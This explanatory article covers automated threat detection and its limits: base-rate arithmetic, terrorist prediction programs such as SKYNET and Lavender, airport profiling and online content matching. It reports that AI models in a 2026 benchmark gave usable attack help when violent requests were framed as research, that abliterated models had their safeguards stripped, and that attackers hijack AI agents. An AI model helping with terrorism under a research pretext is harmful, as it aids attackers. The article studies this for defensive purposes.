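# Computers defending against computers: AI in counter-terrorism and cyber defence, and the arms races it creates

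## What automated defence is, and why most alarms about rare threats are false

Automated defence is the use of software to detect a threat, decide what to do about it, or act on it, with or without a person approving each step. Intelligence agencies use it to look for people who may be planning an attack, and companies and governments use it to guard their computer networks. Milder, everyday examples include spam filters and bank programs that freeze a card after an odd purchase. Some attackers are now programs too, so some defensive software looks for other software.

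These defences all follow the same four-step loop. The defender observes activity such as logins, payments, messages or network traffic, scores how threatening it looks, decides whether the score warrants a response, and acts if it does. The loop then starts again, and the new observations include the effects of any action taken. A person or a program can carry out each step.

| Step | When a person does it | When a program does it |
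|---|---|---|
| Observe | A guard watches camera pictures | A logger records every login and every opened file |
| Score | An analyst judges how odd a payment looks | A detector gives the payment a number between 0 and 1 |
| Decide | A duty officer opens an investigation | A rule picks out everything above a set number |
| Act | An engineer disconnects a machine | Software disconnects the machine or locks the account |

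Few real systems fit entirely in one column. In computer networks, programs took over observing and scoring long ago because there was too much data for people to read. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), estimated that an office with a couple of dozen users could produce a million log records a day. People have kept more of the deciding and acting, which are slower. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the bodies that advise the US government on science, notes that checking alerts and coordinating a response are harder to speed up than the attacker's work, because they involve several teams and a hasty response can break something. This creates steady pressure to let programs decide and act as well.

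### A short history

Intrusion detection, the search for people misusing a computer system, dates from about 1980. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model that shaped much of the later work. In her model, a program uses the computer's logs to build a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves, and flags departures from it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government hoped to do something similar with whole populations. In 2002 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called Total Information Awareness to search records of everyday transactions for patterns of terrorist planning. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry. Much of the research continued under new names in a group that works mainly for the National Security Agency, according to the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist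 Information Awareness Program*.

These systems were meant to raise alarms and leave the rest to people. In August 2016 DARPA tested defence without human help, in a contest where seven machines repaired flaws in their own software while looking for flaws in their rivals'. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the contest's manager, Mike Walker, called it "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed. From 2023, developers connected large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to tools such as web browsers and command lines. The result was the AI agent, a program that uses a language model and such tools to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The same agent can read through a defender's logs or break into a server, depending on who gives it the goal.

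### Who the adversary is

Automated defence now faces three different adversaries. One is people planning violence, who are few and act rarely, and whose preparations (renting a car, buying a one-way ticket) look much like other people's errands. A program that searches for them has very little to learn from.

People who attack through computers are far more numerous and leave plenty of records. Many of them rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes it, but only on machines where somebody installs the patch. The Heartbleed vulnerability was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before it was discovered and repaired in spring 2014. DARPA estimates that by then it had exposed half a million secure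 servers to theft. Other attackers use software that is working as its makers intended. They log in with a stolen password, or they are employees who abuse their legitimate access.

The newest adversary is the AI agent that attacks with little or no human direction. It leaves the same sorts of trace as a human intruder, but it can try many routes at once and change its methods faster than a person can follow. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to assist their operations. A criminal who asks a chatbot to improve one step of a break-in is still a human attacker, but real cases can fall anywhere between that and an agent that carries out the whole attack by itself, from choosing the target to stealing the data. The agent may even be the defender's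 own, if an attacker has hijacked it.

### How a detector works

A detector is a program that scores events, files, messages or people and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. The oldest kinds of detector differ in what they compare each case with.

A signature detector checks for matches against a list of known signs of attack, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the sequence of commands in a familiar exploit. It is quick but misses anything not on the list. In an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory carried out for DARPA in the late 1990s, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen before. Axelsson adds that once a company sells such a product, attackers can study its signatures and vary their methods to avoid a match. The designer can broaden a signature to cover more variations, but it will then also match more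 harmless activity.

Anomaly detectors follow Denning's approach and treat unusual activity as suspect. They can catch threats that have no signature, such as a new kind of attack or an employee misusing a valid account. But they can also flag harmless activity, such as somebody working through the night on a new project. And they can miss a patient intruder who gradually shifts the profile of normal behaviour until it includes the theft.

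Another method is the trained classifier. A developer collects cases that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and a learning program adjusts itself until its scores separate the two groups. Spam filters work this way. Nobody has to write every rule by hand, but the program needs a good supply of labelled threats, and it stays accurate only to the extent that new attacks resemble old ones. Practical systems often combine all these methods, as researchers were already recommending in 1988.

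Whatever method a detector uses to score cases, someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more threats but also produces more false alarms (alarms on harmless cases). At the extreme, the detector flags everything, which gives a perfect detection rate and no information. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more threats, so a vendor who advertises fewer false alarms may only have raised the threshold. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) shows that in published comparisons of intrusion detectors, a lower false-alarm rate can accompany either better detection or more missed attacks, and the overall accuracy figure does not reveal which.

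*One Detector Fits All* (2025) tests, at two settings, a detector of malicious code in packages, the ready-made components from which programmers assemble software. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, and the maintainers got on average 2.48 true and 2.18 false alarms a day. For a single company, where a missed attack would do more harm than a wasted check, they set the threshold to catch 90% of malicious packages, which meant a false-alarm rate of 10% on their test data. The company still averaged only 1.24 false alarms a day, because it uses a small fraction of the packages that pass through the public index. The study reports 97.12% accuracy for the company's 37-day trial, but all 46 alarms were false because no attack on the company's packages occurred in that time.

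### The arithmetic of rare threats

That last result was not specific to one trial. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of real threats that set off the alarm. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set it off. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all cases examined that are real threats.

Suppose the detector examines *N* cases. Of these, *bN* are threats, and *s·b·N* of the threats raise an alarm. The remaining *(1 − b)N* cases are harmless, and *f·(1 − b)·N* of those raise an alarm too. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms, and *N* cancels:

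**P(threat given alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))**

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. Now take a detector that most buyers would consider excellent, with *s* = 99% and *f* = 0.1%, and let one event in a million be hostile. A million events contain one hostile event, which the detector almost certainly catches, and 999,999 harmless ones, of which about 1,000 set off the alarm anyway. So about one alarm in 1,010 is true. The detector classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, and 99.9% of its alarms are false. (A program that never raised an alarm at all would beat it on accuracy, with 99.9999%.)

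People who hear "99%" tend to take it for the chance that an alarm is real, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. In terms of odds, the formula says that the odds of a threat after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by *s/f*. In the example *s/f* is 990, so an alarm is strong evidence. But the odds before the alarm were about a million to one against a threat, so after it they are still about a thousand to one against.

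The table gives the share of alarms that are true for a detector with *s* = 99%.

| Base rate | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

Improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. In the worked example, raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves that share at about one in a thousand, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to about one in a hundred. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate must fall to roughly the base rate.

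### Axelsson's application to computer networks

Axelsson put plausible numbers on this for the small office with its million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are true. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the office gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are true, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

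He then compared his requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to what he required, though he questioned how well results from simulated traffic would apply to a live network. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of the weaker systems' alarms would be genuine.

He also took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false, and from then on treat every alarm with extreme scepticism. Burglars have long known to risk tripping an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff, and that his base rate was an assumption. He also wrote that proving detectors inadequate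 would take as much work as proving them adequate. The formula doesn't depend on any of this, but the numbers to put into it are open to dispute.

Recent results are not much better. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that watch AI agents for signs that an attacker has turned them against their owners. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With 2% of the agents' runs under attack, a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates imply that one alert in 250 would be true. The study also complicates the formula a little, because *f* depended heavily on which harmless runs the detector was tested on. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of the harmless runs chosen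 to be difficult, so a laboratory test with too many easy cases will make a detector look better than it is.

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. An investigation is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is true, multiplied by the damage that catching the threat would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating. If one alarm in 1,010 is true, that damage must exceed the cost of 1,010 investigations. If each check is a ten-minute look at a log, finding one intrusion takes about 168 hours, or four working weeks, which a bank might gladly pay for. If each check means putting a person under surveillance or searching a house, the burden is far greater and falls mostly on innocent people. The calculation also assumes that the analyst examines the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*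 starts from the same dilemma, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

### Ways round the problem

One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second test on the cases that the first one flagged. If the second test has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, it multiplies the odds in the odds version of the formula by another 990. In the worked example, the share of true alarms then rises from one in 1,010 to about one in two, while the combined detection rate falls only from 99% to 98%.

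It is hard to make the two tests independent. If both wrongly flag the same system administrator for running strange commands at midnight, their agreement adds nothing. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's account of its own product, describes something close to a second test at scale. An AI agent searches security incidents already under investigation for pieces of an attack that earlier alerts missed. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct, far above the one in ten or worse that Axelsson estimated for the weaker detectors in his survey. The base rate probably explains part of the difference, since an event within an open incident is much more likely to be hostile than one picked from all the activity on a network. The figure comes from the vendor, covers only alerts that customers chose to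 grade, and doesn't measure how many attacks the agent missed. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of a break-in and highest, at 81.0%, for activity after the intruder was inside, which makes sense because there is more evidence at that point to check one sign against another. Microsoft's reviewers found that some false alarms came from legitimate administrative work that looked like an attack in progress.

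Adding tests also has a limit. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches at least *m* suspicious attributes. As *m* rises, false alarms on innocent people fall very quickly. Detections hold up for a while, but they collapse once *m* exceeds the number of attributes that a real target can be expected to show.

Another remedy is to narrow the search to a group in which real threats are more common. If one case in 1,000 is a real threat, about half of the alarms from the detector in the worked example will be true, without any technical improvement. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, recommend this for terrorism, starting with known suspects and following their connections. The company in the package study also benefited from a narrower search, because it examined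 only the software it used. But the detector can't catch anyone outside the group, so whoever defines the group needs a good independent reason for its limits.

The most effective remedy, where it is available, is a signal that harmless cases never produce. If *f* is zero, every alarm is true no matter how rare the threat. Defenders can create such signals by planting decoys, such as a fake password that legitimate users have no reason to try. In the search for vulnerabilities, a program that reports a flaw can demonstrate it by running a working exploit on a test copy of the software, which will fail if the code is sound. In practice *f* is seldom exactly zero, because a backup program or a curious employee may stumble on a decoy. Many intruders will also never touch it. But a decoy that misses most intruders can still be useful if harmless events rarely set it off. If one event in a million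 is hostile, and a decoy catches one intruder in ten and is set off by one harmless event in ten million, about half of its alarms will be true.

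## Searching for terrorists by computer

Counter-terrorism agencies and internet companies use computers to score people on how likely they are to turn to violence, trace the contacts of people already under suspicion, choose which air travellers to search more closely, and find terrorist videos and texts online. All four tasks follow the loop of observing, scoring, deciding and acting. But real cases are far more common in some tasks than in others, and the consequences of a mistake range from a deleted post to a death.

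| Task | What the program examines | What it looks for | What an alarm can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will turn violent | Records of a whole population | Resemblance to known terrorists | Surveillance, detention or, in war, an air strike |
| Following links | Records of a suspect and his contacts | Shared addresses, phones and cards | An investigator looks at the contact |
| Screening travellers | Bookings and ticket purchases | Names on watch lists, or a risky profile | Questions and a bag search |
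| Finding material online | Uploaded files and posts | Known files, or resemblance to labelled examples | A deleted post or a closed account |

### Predicting who will turn to violence

A predictive search begins with known terrorists. Analysts gather data on them, such as whom they phoned, where they travelled and what they bought, and gather the same data on everybody else. They train a classifier on the two groups and use it to score the whole population. Everyone who scores above a set threshold becomes a lead, although nobody had any reason to suspect them before.

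Real cases are extremely rare. According to The Intercept (2017), Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher and former CIA operations officer, counted 66 jihadist plots in Western countries between 2002 and 2012, with 220 perpetrators. That is about 22 people a year in a population of roughly 700 million. In *The Implication of Terrorism’s Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021), Sageman puts the rate at about 3 new cases per 100 million people a year.

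Among 100 million people, three of them future terrorists, a detector that catches 99% of future terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would probably find all three, but it would also flag about a million innocent people. By the base-rate formula, about one alarm in 337,000 would be true. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a person is a future terrorist by 99, so an alarm would be more likely true than false only after four positive results from tests that err independently. It is hard to think of four independent signs of future violence.

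Sageman counted only jihadists, so the rate for terrorism of every kind is higher. Even if it were a hundred times higher, the detector would still raise more than 3,000 false alarms for each true one. According to The Intercept, some officials suggest narrowing the search by profiling Muslim communities. Sageman argues that this would fail too. If the group makes up a twentieth of the population and contains every future attacker, the detector still flags 50,000 innocent members of one religious minority along with the same three terrorists.

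Sageman expects most of the people wrongly flagged to be open sympathisers, who voice support for a cause but never commit violence unless a government agent entraps them. They share with real terrorists the features that the detector looks for, so checking those features again won't clear them. He warns that pursuing them wastes resources and leads to harassment and even prosecution.

In 2006, Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, a policy director at the libertarian Cato Institute, made a similar case against predictive data mining, which they defined as searching data for previously unknown patterns and using them to predict what will happen. They wrote that it suits many purposes, but that using it to find terrorists would waste money, invade privacy and misdirect investigators' time. Terrorist attacks also provide too little data to learn from. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the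 Rule of Law* (2022), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, points out that police forces mostly use crime prediction for burglary, which supplies plenty of examples, while each terrorist attack tends to be unlike the last.

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council, whose members included a former president of MIT and Seattle's police chief, reached much the same view. It called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted in SmartData Collective). Reason (2009) noted that the committee objected to scanning the general population for suspicious patterns, but not to data mining on particular suspects.

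Defenders of prediction reply that officials need not treat a score as proof of guilt. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, McKendrick (2019) argues that security services already make predictions, because they can't watch everyone and must choose whom to watch. For her, the question is whether software can improve that choice. Better predictions might even reduce the number of people under intrusive surveillance, provided the law limits what officials may do based on a score.

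Computer searches should be compared with how agencies find leads now. In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the speaker estimates that the FBI chased more than 10 million terrorism leads and found fewer than a thousand terrorists. By this rough estimate, fewer than one lead in 10,000 was good, and no computer had selected those leads. A program would be useful even if it only sorted such leads into a better order.

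McKendrick's best example supports using an algorithm to rank people on an existing list, where terrorists are much more common than in the general public. Before the suicide bombing in Manchester in May 2017, an experimental algorithm had picked out the bomber as someone who deserved a closer look. He was already in MI5's files as a former subject of interest. We can't tell from this example how many harmless people the algorithm also picked out, and the attack still happened.

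Other evidence for prediction is thin, as McKendrick admits. A start-up called PredictifyMe claimed 72% accuracy in predicting suicide attacks, but nobody could validate the claim and the company collapsed. US immigration officials wanted software to identify dangerous visa applicants, then gave up in 2018 because no such product existed. Secrecy makes both sides' claims hard to check. When a Senate committee asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) answered that it was difficult even to determine which security programmes used it. When a program has searched a whole population, the arithmetic is enough to rule out acting on its score alone. It is not known whether ranking an existing list helps, and only the agencies have the data to find out.

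### SKYNET and Lavender

SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency, is the best-documented attempt to search a population for terrorists. Leaked documents that The Intercept published in 2015 describe it analysing the phone metadata of 55 million people in Pakistan (records of their calls and movements, but not their conversations). The agency trained a machine-learning algorithm on the records of a small group of known couriers, who carried messages between terrorists, and used it to look for other phones with a similar pattern of use.

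McKendrick reports that SKYNET, with its threshold set to catch half of the known couriers, wrongly flagged 0.008% of other people. That comes to 4,400 people out of 55 million, and she calculates that it would have been some 15,000 if the NSA had applied SKYNET to all of Pakistan. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (Yee, 2025) takes a rate of 0.18% from the leaked slides, which would mean 99,000 false alarms among the 55 million. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, about one in ten of the people flagged would have been a courier at the lower rate, and one in 200 at the higher.

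Either figure might justify an hour of an analyst's time, but nowhere near a killing. McKendrick concludes that the model didn't work on its own but showed that ordinary phone records have some predictive value. Even that conclusion depends on a detection rate measured on a handful of people the agency had already found. Couriers who had escaped its notice may well have used their phones differently.

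Yee writes that the United States used SKYNET to help choose targets for CIA drone strikes, but his source is a 2020 article rather than the leaked documents. SKYNET scored phones, so someone still had to work out who was carrying them, and the false-alarm rate leaves out errors made at that step. Yee quotes a whistleblower who said analysts would link a phone to a suspect, then discover months or years later that it had been his mother's all along.

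In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas's armed wing or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report drew on interviews with six intelligence officers, who said that early in the war the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that the army had checked a sample and found about 10% of the marks to be wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike.

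The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts examine every target independently. Outsiders can't verify these claims, because the army has not published the program's design or any test results.

If the officers' figures are right, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Their 10% is the share of alarms that are false, and the same share for Sageman's imaginary detector was over 99.99%. Lavender's share could be so much lower because an armed organisation with tens of thousands of members, in a population of about two million, gives a base rate above one in a hundred. The base-rate objection is therefore much weaker here than against mass screening in peacetime, where it is decisive. The objection to Lavender is that people it wrongly marked could be killed,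 along with anyone near them.

### What the label "terrorist" measures

Calculating a false-alarm rate also requires knowing which alarms were false. All these programs learn from examples that people have labelled, and Yee argues that the label "terrorist" is too unreliable for this. Scholars have produced more than 100 definitions of terrorism, and a recent review found that they have at most violence in common. A 2014 Saudi law counted even a call for atheism as terrorism. Whether people call a bombing terrorism depends partly on whether they think it legitimate, so they can't settle the question by measurement as they could a man's height.

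A program trained on an agency's labels will copy that agency's judgements. Yee recalls that before 2012 the US government routinely left men and boys of military age out of its counts of civilians killed by drones, treating them as combatants by default. A program trained on such records would learn to treat being a young man in a district where drones strike as evidence of militancy, and it would appear accurate when tested against the same records.

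Yee sets three conditions that a model should meet. It must define terrorism in a way that the people concerned have good reason to accept. Its results must agree with those of other sound measures. And it must keep measuring the same thing even when the meaning of the word changes. He thinks most models fail all three. He contrasts a model with a claimed accuracy of 95% with another whose false-alarm rate reached 21%, but the first predicted the type of weapon and the second the location of attacks, so the comparison proves little. His stronger evidence is that most researchers take their training data from the Global Terrorism Database, where the perpetrators of nearly half of the attacks from 2002 to 2019 are unknown.

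He concludes that agencies should use machine learning at most to identify particular individuals, such as al-Qaeda members proven to have committed violence, and not to pick out possible terrorists from a general class or to forecast attacks.

The argument is strongest against broad labels. "Courier" is narrower, since a person either carries messages for a group or doesn't. But a program that has learned how couriers use their phones can only show that someone uses a phone that way, and a travelling salesman may do so too. Yee's rejection of forecasting looks too sweeping, because a model can predict where bombs will go off without anyone agreeing on what terrorism is. McKendrick describes simple models built on the fact that one attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards, as with burglaries. Their predictions were surprisingly accurate, and they can be used to send guards to a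 place without putting anyone under suspicion.

### Following links from a known suspect

Yee's exception for particular individuals is close to what Jonas and Harper recommended. Investigators start with one person they have a specific reason to suspect. Software collects that person's phone numbers, addresses and payment cards, and searches other records for the same details. An investigator reviews the people it finds and decides whether to repeat the search starting from them. Because the software searches for connections to a suspect, it doesn't require a theory of what terrorists are like.

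The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were easy to connect to one another. Technology Liberation Front's *Finding Suspects Isn't the Problem* (2006) quotes Jonas and Harper, who note that the hijackers lived together, shared post-office boxes and frequent-flyer numbers, and booked flights with the same credit cards. Two shared a flat in San Diego, and two others rented one mailbox in Florida for a year. The US government had information about key members of the plot before the attack, and the official commission of inquiry found that the government might have derailed the plan by pursuing the leads it had.

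This search would have been harder before the attack than it looks in hindsight, because investigators did not yet know which nineteen names to look up. Each suspect would also have led them to landlords, colleagues and relatives. If everyone has 100 contacts, a search two steps out from one suspect covers up to 10,000 people, and a search three steps out covers up to a million, which is mass screening again. Investigators therefore have to favour rare ties, such as a shared credit card, over common ones, such as calls to the same restaurant.

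Jonas and Harper's method makes the best use of an existing lead, but it can't find an attacker with no ties to anyone already under suspicion. Security services worry about such people, and McKendrick cites them in her case for wider analysis. After four attacks in Britain in 2017, an official review asked for a step change in the use of data to detect both known suspects and people unknown to the services.

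### Screening air passengers

Airports can't search everyone thoroughly, so they search some people more than others. Software compares each booking with watch lists of named suspects, and may also score the passenger against a profile. In 1999 the US aviation authority began using a profiling system called CAPS. It calculated a threat score from each passenger's ticket-purchase history, then selected the highest scorers on each flight, and a few people at random, for extra screening. In total, it reportedly selected between 2% and 8% of passengers. The government kept the profile secret so that terrorists couldn't learn to avoid it.

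*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for an MIT course, showed that a terrorist group doesn't need to know the profile to evade it, because passengers can tell when an airport has singled them out. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight with nothing illegal in his bags. If the airport gives him extra screening, the group tries someone else. Once a member has flown several times without extra screening, the group sends him with a bomb.

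Their model is short enough to follow in full. An airport can afford to give 8% of passengers a thorough search, which catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time. Everyone else gets the basic check, which catches 25%. If the airport picks the 8% at random, it catches 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of attackers. Under profiling it picks 2% at random and uses the other 6% of its capacity on high scorers. Let *C* be the chance that the profile selects the attacker. The chance of catching him then simplifies to

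**P(caught) = 26% + C/2**

Profiling beats random selection when *C*, the share of terrorists the profile flags, is above 6%. Any reasonably good profile will exceed that against terrorists who haven't tested it. If it flags a third of them, the airport catches about 43%. But repeated probing pushes *C* towards zero, and the airport then catches only 26%, fewer than it would catch without a profile.

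Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated how many trial flights this takes, running 7,000 attacks for each of several assumed distributions of scores. After four flights without extra screening, profiling did worse than random selection, and after six the profile was useless. Making the profile more accurate hardly changed those numbers. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that Mohamed Atta and the other hijackers had taken the same flights in the weeks before 11 September to see whether they would arouse suspicion.

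Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, answered that probing can also deter a terrorist. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The basic check stops him 20% of the time and the thorough check 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting him for the thorough check. If he doesn't probe, his chance of success is 41%, so he attacks. If he does probe, there is a 60% chance he learns that the profile selects him, which leaves him only a 15% chance of success, so he gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Probing therefore lowers his overall chance to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

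That result depends on his being alone. If he has one accomplice whom the profile scores independently, the chance that at least one of them passes the trial is 64%. The pair's chance of success is then 51%, higher than if they hadn't probed. So the disagreement is about how many members a group can risk testing and whether their scores are independent. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that they are, since intelligence services may notice that the members know each other. They also stress that all their numbers are guesses.

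Both papers favour spending money on better basic screening, which raises the chance of catching any attacker, including one the profile has missed. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the success rate of basic screening from 25% to 40% increases the chance of catching an attacker under random selection from 29% to nearly 43%. A profile is also worthless if the thorough search doesn't find the weapon. On 11 September the profiling system flagged six of the nineteen hijackers, and airport staff singled out three more because of their travel documents. All nine boarded, because the extra screening didn't look for box cutters.

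### Finding terrorist material online

An internet company that wants to remove terrorist material can start with files that somebody has already identified. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns the file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. It then shares the hash with other companies, which can compare it with the hash of everything their users upload without needing the original file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies use perceptual hashes for pictures and video, which change only slightly when the image does. They set a threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match.

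The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the main shared database of hashes. Nearly all the leading AI laboratories or their parent companies have since joined, according to the forum's academic research network, GNET (2026). The attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, which the gunman livestreamed, exposed the limits of matching. Users edited the video into more than 800 visibly different versions. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 were removed only after they had appeared on the site.

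Those users were probing Facebook's filter much as Chakrabarti and Strauss's terrorists probed airport security, but with far less effort. Someone whose upload fails knows at once, and can crop the picture and try again within a minute. Each new version needs its own hash, which the defender can add only after that version appears.

Hash-matching can't recognise a new video, so companies also use classifiers trained on posts that moderators have labelled. Terrorist posts make up a far larger share of uploads than terrorists do of the population, and moderators can collect thousands of examples, so these detectors avoid the worst of Sageman's problem. They have trouble with context, because the same footage of an execution may be propaganda in one post, a news report in another and evidence of a war crime in a third. In 2017 YouTube introduced new software to find extremist content and took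 down thousands of videos in which Syrians had documented their civil war.

A language model can do better because it can read the caption, the replies and the company's written policy along with the post. It still can't determine who the poster is or what he intends, and whoever writes the policy faces Yee's problem of definition again. GNET found that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention extremism in the safety documents for recent models but don't define it there.

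How much these errors matter depends on what the company does next. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, developed a scheme that shows videos arguing against Islamic State to people who seem susceptible to its propaganda. If the scheme picks the wrong person, that person sees an irrelevant video, whereas deleting a Syrian archive by mistake may destroy the only record of a crime.

### When the user asks an AI model for help

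Companies that offer chatbots now also need to identify users who want help with an attack. An AI model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) must often detect these users from a single message.

In July 2026 the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced the first benchmark of AI models devoted to terrorist misuse, at a launch during the United Nations' Counter-Terrorism Week. The organisation helps governments and internet companies deal with terrorist material, and the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports it, according to DW. It tested 27 models, including 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It asked for help with 26 of the about 150 kinds of misuse it had catalogued, using single questions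 in English with no follow-up. It varied the stated purpose from openly violent to academic, and compared the answers with what a web search would turn up.

The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in 15% they began with a refusal but then gave the information. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. When the testers presented violent requests as research without changing their technical content, the share the models fulfilled rose from 17% to 42%.

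Tech Against Terrorism devised the questions, graded the answers and paid for the work, and it offers to help developers fix the problems it found. That is a reason to replicate the study, but not to dismiss its results. The overall figures are reasonably reliable because they are based on nearly 2,500 responses. The ranking of models, which lists Anthropic's Claude and the Emirati model Falcon3 as the safest, is less reliable because each model gave only about 90 responses, which leaves a margin of error of around ten percentage points.

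The research result can also be read in two ways. Tech Against Terrorism treats it as a weakness in the safeguards, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. But some people who say so are telling the truth, and a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to refuse them all or help everyone. The difficulty, as with the execution video, is not knowing who is asking.

Two of the open-weight models had no safeguards because someone had removed them with a technique called abliteration. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, and when it runs on a private computer, no company is monitoring the user's requests for signs of misuse.

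It is less clear how much this helps terrorists in practice. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without AI. Broekaert and Clarke conclude in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately worsens more likely threats, such as propaganda and operational planning. They also say that small gains in efficiency can accumulate.

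### The dispute over legal limits

A government that acts on a prediction can take away someone's liberty, which is a more serious consequence than a chatbot's refusal to answer. Since 2001 many states have made it easier to act before a crime happens. In 2006 the Netherlands lowered the threshold for special investigative powers in terrorism cases from "reasonable suspicion" to mere "indications". A French law of 2017 made house searches and residence orders ordinary tools of counter-terrorism. In the same year Germany's federal police introduced RADAR-iTE, a tool that rates the risk from suspected Islamist extremists. Those rated high-risk may face phone-tapping, electronic monitoring or preventive detention.

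ICCT raises several legal objections to basing such measures on a program's output. Police traditionally needed objective information about what a particular person had done, whereas a predictive model may flag someone for resembling other people. The authorities must show that a measure is necessary, which they can't properly do if they don't understand how the model reached its result. The person affected can't contest the measure for the same reason. In an extreme case, China uses predictive software against Uyghurs in Xinjiang and often sends people the software flags to "re-education" centres, without charge or trial and with no way to challenge the decision.

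McKendrick accepts many of these concerns, but she says existing rules, which mostly restrict what data a government may collect, can make analysis less useful without protecting people much. She would give agencies broader access to less intrusive data and directly regulate what they do with the results. Europe's courts have been wary of such access. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked an agreement to send passenger records to Canada, partly because Canada would analyse them automatically. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether one trusts a government to obey limits on how it uses data it already has.

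New AI laws also tend to exempt national security. The EU's AI Act bans software that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. But it exempts systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also lets governments exclude national security activities from its rules, though they must still respect international human-rights law. Supporters of such exemptions say that security is each state's responsibility and that disclosure would help terrorists. Critics answer that the exemptions leave the most dangerous uses of AI with the weakest oversight.

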